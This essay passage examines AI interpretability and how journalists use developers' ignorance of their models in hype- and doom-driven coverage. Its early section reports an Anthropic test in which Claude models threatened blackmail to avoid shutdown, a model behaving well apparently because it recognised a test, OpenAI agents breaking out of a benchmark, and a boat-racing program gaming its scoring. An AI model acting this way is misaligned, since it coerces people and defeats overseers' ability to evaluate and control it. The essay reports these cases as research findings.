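None of this yet lets a developer predict what the next model will be able to do, a problem Bowman had raised in 2023. Mathematics has since provided an example. In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, discussing a program that played Atari games, observed that AI systems couldn't apply their skills outside the domain they had trained on. When the same interviewer spoke to her again in July 2026, for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, a language model had recently solved a long-standing problem of Paul Erdős's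 by combining two areas of mathematics in a new way. Neither Mitchell nor the interviewer could explain how the model had found the solution.

Developers could show that they understood this by publishing correct predictions, before they train a model, of what it will and won't be able to do. At present, even tests run after training can mislead. Mitchell described an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams and still did well when researchers left the diagrams out, because something in the wording gave away the answers. She thinks AI researchers replicate each other's experiments too rarely to catch many such mistakes.

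Behaviour is harder still to predict, because a model may act differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. In one test staged by Anthropic, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models had threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. In 2026, the researchers found the words "fake" and "fictional" in Sonnet 4.5's Jacobian lens readout before it had written anything. When they suppressed the patterns for those words and reran the test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic found this concerning because the earlier good behaviour may have depended partly on the model recognising a test.

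Suppressing the patterns could have disturbed the model in other ways, and the scenario is contrived. But models also behave unexpectedly outside contrived scenarios. In July 2026, as Henry recounts, OpenAI's agents broke out of a benchmark and into Hugging Face. OpenAI could trace the boat-racing program's behavior to a fault in the scoring rules. To anticipate what the agents did, a developer would need to predict how a model will act in situations unlike any of its tests, including ones it doesn't take for tests. The lens may help, but Gurnee and colleagues don't call it sufficient. If training has reinforced a bad behavior often enough, the model might carry it out without any sign in the readout.

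### AI and dark matter

Resnick wrote of "many shades" of not knowing. Physicists don't know what dark matter is, whereas AI researchers know exactly what a model consists of but can't explain how its parts work together. In this respect, a language model is more like the 302-neuron worm than like dark matter.

The best reason to call AI an open question is that researchers can experiment on it so freely. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a model's representation of a spider with that of an ant to see what would happen, and they could repeat the experiment on the same model as often as they liked. Astronomers can't run a similar experiment by replacing the dark matter in a galaxy with something else.

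Making AI doesn't mean understanding it, but the people who make it have some control over how hard it is to understand. Cammarata retrained an old image model with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 percent. Some of the ignorance about AI therefore results from engineering choices, and a company that releases a model before anyone has studied it properly has chosen to accept that ignorance. Physicists can't redesign dark matter to make it easier to study, so the comparison between AI and a natural mystery is weaker, even if the question about a particular model remains open.

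The subject also changes faster than people can study it. One of the hosts of Mitchell's interview said anything they told listeners could be obsolete within a week. An explanation of Sonnet 4.5 may not apply to its successors, whereas a discovery about dark matter would stay true. Comparing many models, as inneratom-ai did, is a way round this because the aim is to find patterns that outlast any one product. Until there are more such comparisons, the question of how AI works has to be asked about each system separately.

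Company control most weakens the label "open scientific question". In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache commented on the Jacobian lens study, drawing on several rounds of exchanges with an Anthropic researcher while the report was still changing, partly in response to their queries. They disclose this, but it shows how outside scientists may depend on the company whose product they are assessing. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters makes a similar complaint about the neuron findings, since nobody outside the companies knows whether the findings hold for models whose designs are private.

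Mitchell couldn't judge how original the Erdős solution was, partly because she didn't know what the model had trained on. The training data is a company secret, like Northpointe's formula for risk scores, and the model's developer could presumably tell her much about it without any new scientific discovery. How the model turned that data into a proof is an open question, and outsiders could investigate it better if they could see the data.

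## The same unknown in hype-driven and doom-driven coverage

Journalists and campaigners use the fact that developers can't fully explain their models to support very different conclusions. Hype-driven coverage centres on what people promise AI will achieve. Its writers select new abilities, investments and executives' forecasts, and suggest that readers should adopt AI, invest in it or keep regulators away from it. Doom-driven coverage centres on the prospect of AI causing a catastrophe. Its writers select alarming test results and insiders' warnings, and usually conclude that somebody must restrain the developers.

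Coverage counts as hype-driven or doom-driven when the promise or the catastrophe determines which facts the writer includes, whether or not the story is true. A journalist who reported that a language model had solved an Erdős problem could be excited and also correct, and a warning of disaster may be correct too.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, say hype requires both extravagant language, such as talk of revolutions and breakthroughs, and a rise in media attention. They use the word only for optimism, but note that other researchers also apply it to dystopian fears. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a scheme that sorts AI news into four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible), immediate societal risks and balanced risks. Resnick's articles on word associations and risk scores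 fall under immediate societal risks, so they are neither hype-driven nor doom-driven.

### What most AI news looks like

Most AI coverage is mixed. In *Perceptions of AI*, a study from CARMA, a company that monitors news for businesses, Sanchis (2026) evaluated 6,006 articles that 500 leading outlets published in 45 markets between January and June 2026. She rated 47 percent positive, 28 percent negative, and the rest factual or balanced. She found that the articles mentioned opportunities about twice as often as risks and generally described the risks in a moderate tone.

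Coverage had been more positive a year earlier. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) reports that 57 percent of articles in 2025 were positive, based on 12,000 articles in 37 markets. The two studies covered different numbers of markets, which may account for some of the drop.

Other studies give different proportions because they count different things. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* looked only at headlines. Of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, it rated 18.3 percent positive, 5.1 percent negative and most neutral. For Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), human coders rated 47 percent of 498 Danish articles about AI in companies positive.

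A negative tone doesn't show that reporters are especially worried about AI, either. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to rate 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. (This is Andrew Piper of McGill University, not Vox's Kelsey Piper.) They estimated that 33.1 percent of the North American articles on AI were negative, a much higher share than in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were negative more often, at 40.8 percent.

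The choice of sources also affects the tone. Vicsek and her co-authors studied 208 articles published in three leading American newspapers in the year to June 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The coverage was mostly cautious, but articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. In Sanchis' 2026 sample, 30 percent of the leading commentators were chief executives and 14 percent were academics.

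None of these figures measures how often reporters treat AI as unexplained, though Sanchis tracked "AI is a black box" as one of 16 storylines. It wasn't among the top four, which were about productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and an arms race. She also found that transparency about how AI works came last among five factors the media connected with trust in it, at 9 percent, whereas the public ranked it second, at 21 percent. "Transparency" could mean that companies disclose more or that scientists understand more, but the public seems to want more explanation than it gets.

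### Four uses of one fact

In June 2025 the news site Axios ran a column that said the "scariest AI reality" is that companies don't know exactly why or how their language models work. The writers quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic admitting this. They also asked ChatGPT to explain the problem, though it is hardly an authority on its own workings, and had someone at OpenAI confirm that its answer was accurate.

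The writers denied being alarmists or "doomers", and they included other views, such as an Apple paper arguing that reasoning models fail on sufficiently complex problems and the companies' case that people will learn to control AI before it does serious damage. But they moved quickly from the black box to Elon Musk's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad", and then to *AI 2027*, a speculative report in which competition with China pushes AI beyond human control. They didn't explain why not understanding a model makes that outcome likely.

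It also covers very little of what researchers had explained. The writers pointed readers to one Anthropic paper in brackets but described none of its findings. They complained that neither the government nor the public was demanding more scrutiny, and noted that the House of Representatives had voted to stop states regulating AI for ten years, but they proposed no rule of their own. They twice told readers to "sit with that", which leaves a worried person with little to do.

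Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same fact in a much longer argument. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. A page on the book's website, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, opens with the answer "No." They guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be to tackle AI's big problems. They also say that researchers have less than a thousandth of the understanding Deep Blue's engineers had, but admit that they didn't calculate this figure.

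They nevertheless explain more about the research than Axios did. They describe a demonstration by Transluce, an independent laboratory, which asked a small version of Meta's Llama model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger. The model chose 9.11. The researchers found that some of the most active parts of the network were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky writes that he applauded, but that the same repair would have been trivial in a handwritten five-line program.

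The lack of understanding supports only part of their case. If nobody can read a model's goals, nobody can confirm that they are safe, but they could still be harmless. The case for extinction also requires arguments that AI will become much more capable than people and will pursue ends that kill them. They also say that interpretability would not be enough, because being able to read a system's thoughts doesn't mean being able to change them at will. So a breakthrough in interpretability would weaken their argument without answering it. The page also omits behavioural tests, which can catch some dangers without any explanation of the model, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4.

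On this page the book supports spending a billion dollars on interpretability, but the remedy its title implies is not to build such AI at all. Yudkowsky had already demanded this in March 2023, in the Time essay that Hassenfeld raised with Sigal Samuel. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He argued that states should enforce the halt even if that meant destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also doubted that researchers could make AI safe in anything close to the few years Samuel had in mind.

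Investors have also denied that the black box exists. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told the American president in 2023, and later the British Parliament, that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm named no such advancements. It described the black box as a concern raised by advocates of safety guidelines, and claimed that resolving it ensured the integrity of open-source models. Lawmakers who believed this would have had one less reason to regulate those models.

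The claim was false. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known that. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had also made the claim at a US Senate forum, later conceded it wasn't true. John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the statement, said he hadn't proofread it and didn't care much about the issue. Yudkowsky and Soares, who oppose the firm, know of no attempt to correct the record with either government.

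This was lobbying rather than hype-driven journalism, but it shows why a promoter might want to remove the unknown from a story. A reporter who repeated the statement without calling an interpretability researcher would have told readers that one of the main open questions about AI was settled.

*The Black Box* treated what is unknown about AI as a reason for inquiry and caution. Bowman explained the training process first, so listeners could tell roughly where knowledge ended. The series had no guest who opposed slowing down. Its makers encouraged scepticism, which is more than Axios asked for and much less than Yudkowsky did.

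Radiolab took the same approach as *Unexplainable* in *The Alien in the Room* (2025). The reporter Simon Adler complained that AI coverage had become a debate between people who think AI will destroy everyone and people who think it is just mimicry. He didn't know whom to believe, and thought this was because he didn't know what AI was. So he described a simple network that recognises circles. A grid of 100 light bulbs represents the picture, with wires running to ten more bulbs and then to a single bulb that lights up for a circle. Training adjusts the wires until the last bulb is usually right. Adler said nobody knows which clues the middle bulbs have learned to detect.

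The example is clear but slightly exaggerates the difficulty. In a network that small, somebody could draw the strengths of the hundred wires into each middle bulb as a picture and would probably recognise something in it, such as a curve. Most of the difficulty comes from having billions of wires and many layers.

### Good Robot

*Unexplainable* returned to AI in January 2025 with an episode on whether machines could ever feel, the kind of open question the show usually covers. Two months later it ran *Good Robot*, a four-part series hosted by Julia Longoria and made with Future Perfect, the Vox section where Samuel and Kelsey Piper worked. Vox (2025) announced that Longoria would examine both the hype about AI and its potential horrors.

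Longoria spent a year on the series, according to *The beliefs AI is built on*, an interview with her on another Vox podcast. She wanted to understand why many of the technologists who promise that AI will solve the world's problems also warn that it might destroy humanity. *Good Robot* is mostly about the people who build AI, fund it and argue about it, while *The Black Box* focused on the mystery of the technology itself.

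Vox's episode descriptions show how Longoria arranged the rival camps. The first episode is about a thinker who warned of catastrophe before AI was a mainstream obsession, and about why billionaires came to worry about paper clips, a reference to a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paper clips uses up everything on Earth to do it. The second is about technologists who say that AI is already harming people and ask whether anyone takes them seriously. In the third, Longoria returns to a parable about a drowning child, which persuaded some people that they should do as much good as possible, and asks whether building AI is the way to do it. The last is about what ordinary people can do.

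This arrangement gives documented harms their own episode, which *The Black Box* didn't do. It also presents both hope and fear as beliefs with a history, so a listener can ask where a forecast came from before accepting it. But learning why people believe a forecast doesn't settle whether they are right, so the listener also needs the technical evidence. The paper-clip story might appeal to billionaires for bad reasons and still describe a real fault in how engineers specify goals, one that OpenAI's boat demonstrated on a very small scale.

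There is no sign that Resnick took part. Vox's announcement names Longoria, Hassenfeld, Byrd Pinkerton and Meradith Hoddinott as the show's hosts, and its April 2025 description of the *Unexplainable* team lists the same four people. Resnick could have worked on the series as an editor without being named in either place.

### "AI realism"

Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, the journalists who had hosted the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, started a new AI show with NPR in October 2026. In *Introducing Machine Gods*, Newton and Roose (2026) called their approach "AI realism". They described a public conversation that swings between sceptics, who think language models have flaws that will keep them from superintelligence, and accelerationists, such as the Andreessen Horowitz wing of the Republican Party, who want the government to push the technology forward as fast as possible.

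They didn't place people who fear catastrophe at either pole, and promised to take their warnings seriously because those people had been right about a lot for a long time. But they didn't want to be "doomer *journalists*", since coverage that offers only panic can leave an audience feeling helpless. They also wanted to ask what could go right, and mentioned the pleasure of building things with AI and of watching software solve old mathematical problems.

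Newton and Roose offered listeners "considered uncertainty", mainly about the future. They said dystopia, utopia and much in between were all still possible, and that people's choices would decide which came about. Resnick's intellectual humility sounds similar, but his mysteries are mostly about how something works now. Scientists can investigate what a model does when it answers a question about spiders, but no experiment today can show what voters and companies will choose over the next few years.

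The two kinds of uncertainty call for different reporting. For the first, a journalist needs to find out what researchers have tested and what they would test next. For the second, a journalist has to follow laws, elections and corporate decisions, and say how each one changes the odds. Newton and Roose plan a news show twice a week, so it makes sense that they chose the second. They suspect both the hype and doom camps of self-interest, but they have their own interest too, because they raised money for a company that depends on people wanting to hear about AI.

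### Objections to presenting AI as a mystery

Some critics think talk of mystery is itself promotion. A company that says it can't understand its own product also implies that the product is extraordinary. Axios noted that AI companies "marvel at the mystery", and that Amodei called the lack of understanding a serious risk while his company boasted of ever more powerful models. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna attack such grand claims on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In the 2026 episode *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos*, they criticized essays by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg about "superhuman AI".

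A related worry is that if AI is portrayed as an unknowable alien, nobody seems responsible for what it does. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) tried to measure the anxiety that newspapers convey when they portray AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. It is fair to call current models opaque, but much less fair to call them independent of humans, because people choose their training data, decide when to release them and profit from them. João Magalhães makes a similar complaint in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. He and Rik Smit studied three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, and found that reporters hadn't simply hyped AI but had often treated its arrival as unavoidable, which Magalhães thinks served the interests of Big Tech.

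Andreessen Horowitz is a counterexample to the first complaint, because it had a large financial interest in AI and said that the mystery was solved. People with money at stake have found it convenient to claim that AI is a mystery and also that it isn't, so their motives can't show which claim is true. Some of the evidence that models are hard to explain also comes from researchers outside the companies that sell them.

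The complaint about excuses is harder to dismiss, but a reporter can answer it by saying who made each decision. Amazon's engineers couldn't be sure what their hiring tool had learned, but Amazon was still responsible for deciding whether to use it. If anything, a company is more responsible for selling a product it can't explain.

Another objection is that attention to the unknown distracts from known harms. A biased risk score, for example, can harm a defendant whether or not anyone ever explains how language models work. Sanchis' figures give this objection some support. Bias, the subject of both of Resnick's articles, made up only 3 percent of the objections to AI in her 2026 sample, although some of the 32 percent she classed as general ethical concerns may overlap with it.

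Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi studied a version of this worry and found that stories about AI as a threat to human existence do not distract people from its immediate harms, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025). The finding is reassuring about audiences, but the objection still applies to editors, who have a limited number of episodes and reporters. A programme about how little researchers understand might also affect audiences differently from stories of catastrophe. *The Black Box* partly avoided the problem by including Amazon's tool, though it gave more attention to a boat in a video game.

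Finally, a journalist who takes a position between two camps may create a false balance. Andreessen Horowitz was wrong that researchers had solved the black box by 2023, and a story that gave the firm and Nanda equal weight would have misled its readers. Some sceptical claims have also become outdated. Axios used the Apple paper as a "reality check" in 2025, but a reporter who cited it in late 2026 as evidence of AI's limits would have to account for the mathematics that models have done since.

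Newton and Roose can reply that taking a middle position on the future doesn't commit them to one on every question, and their respect for safety warnings shows that they do take sides. Their statement that every outcome is "still possible" is weaker, because it would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were 1 percent or 50 percent, and a government would have reason to act very differently in the two cases. Musk at least gave a number, though Axios didn't report how he got it. A reporter could ask him whether any evidence supported the estimate and what might change it.
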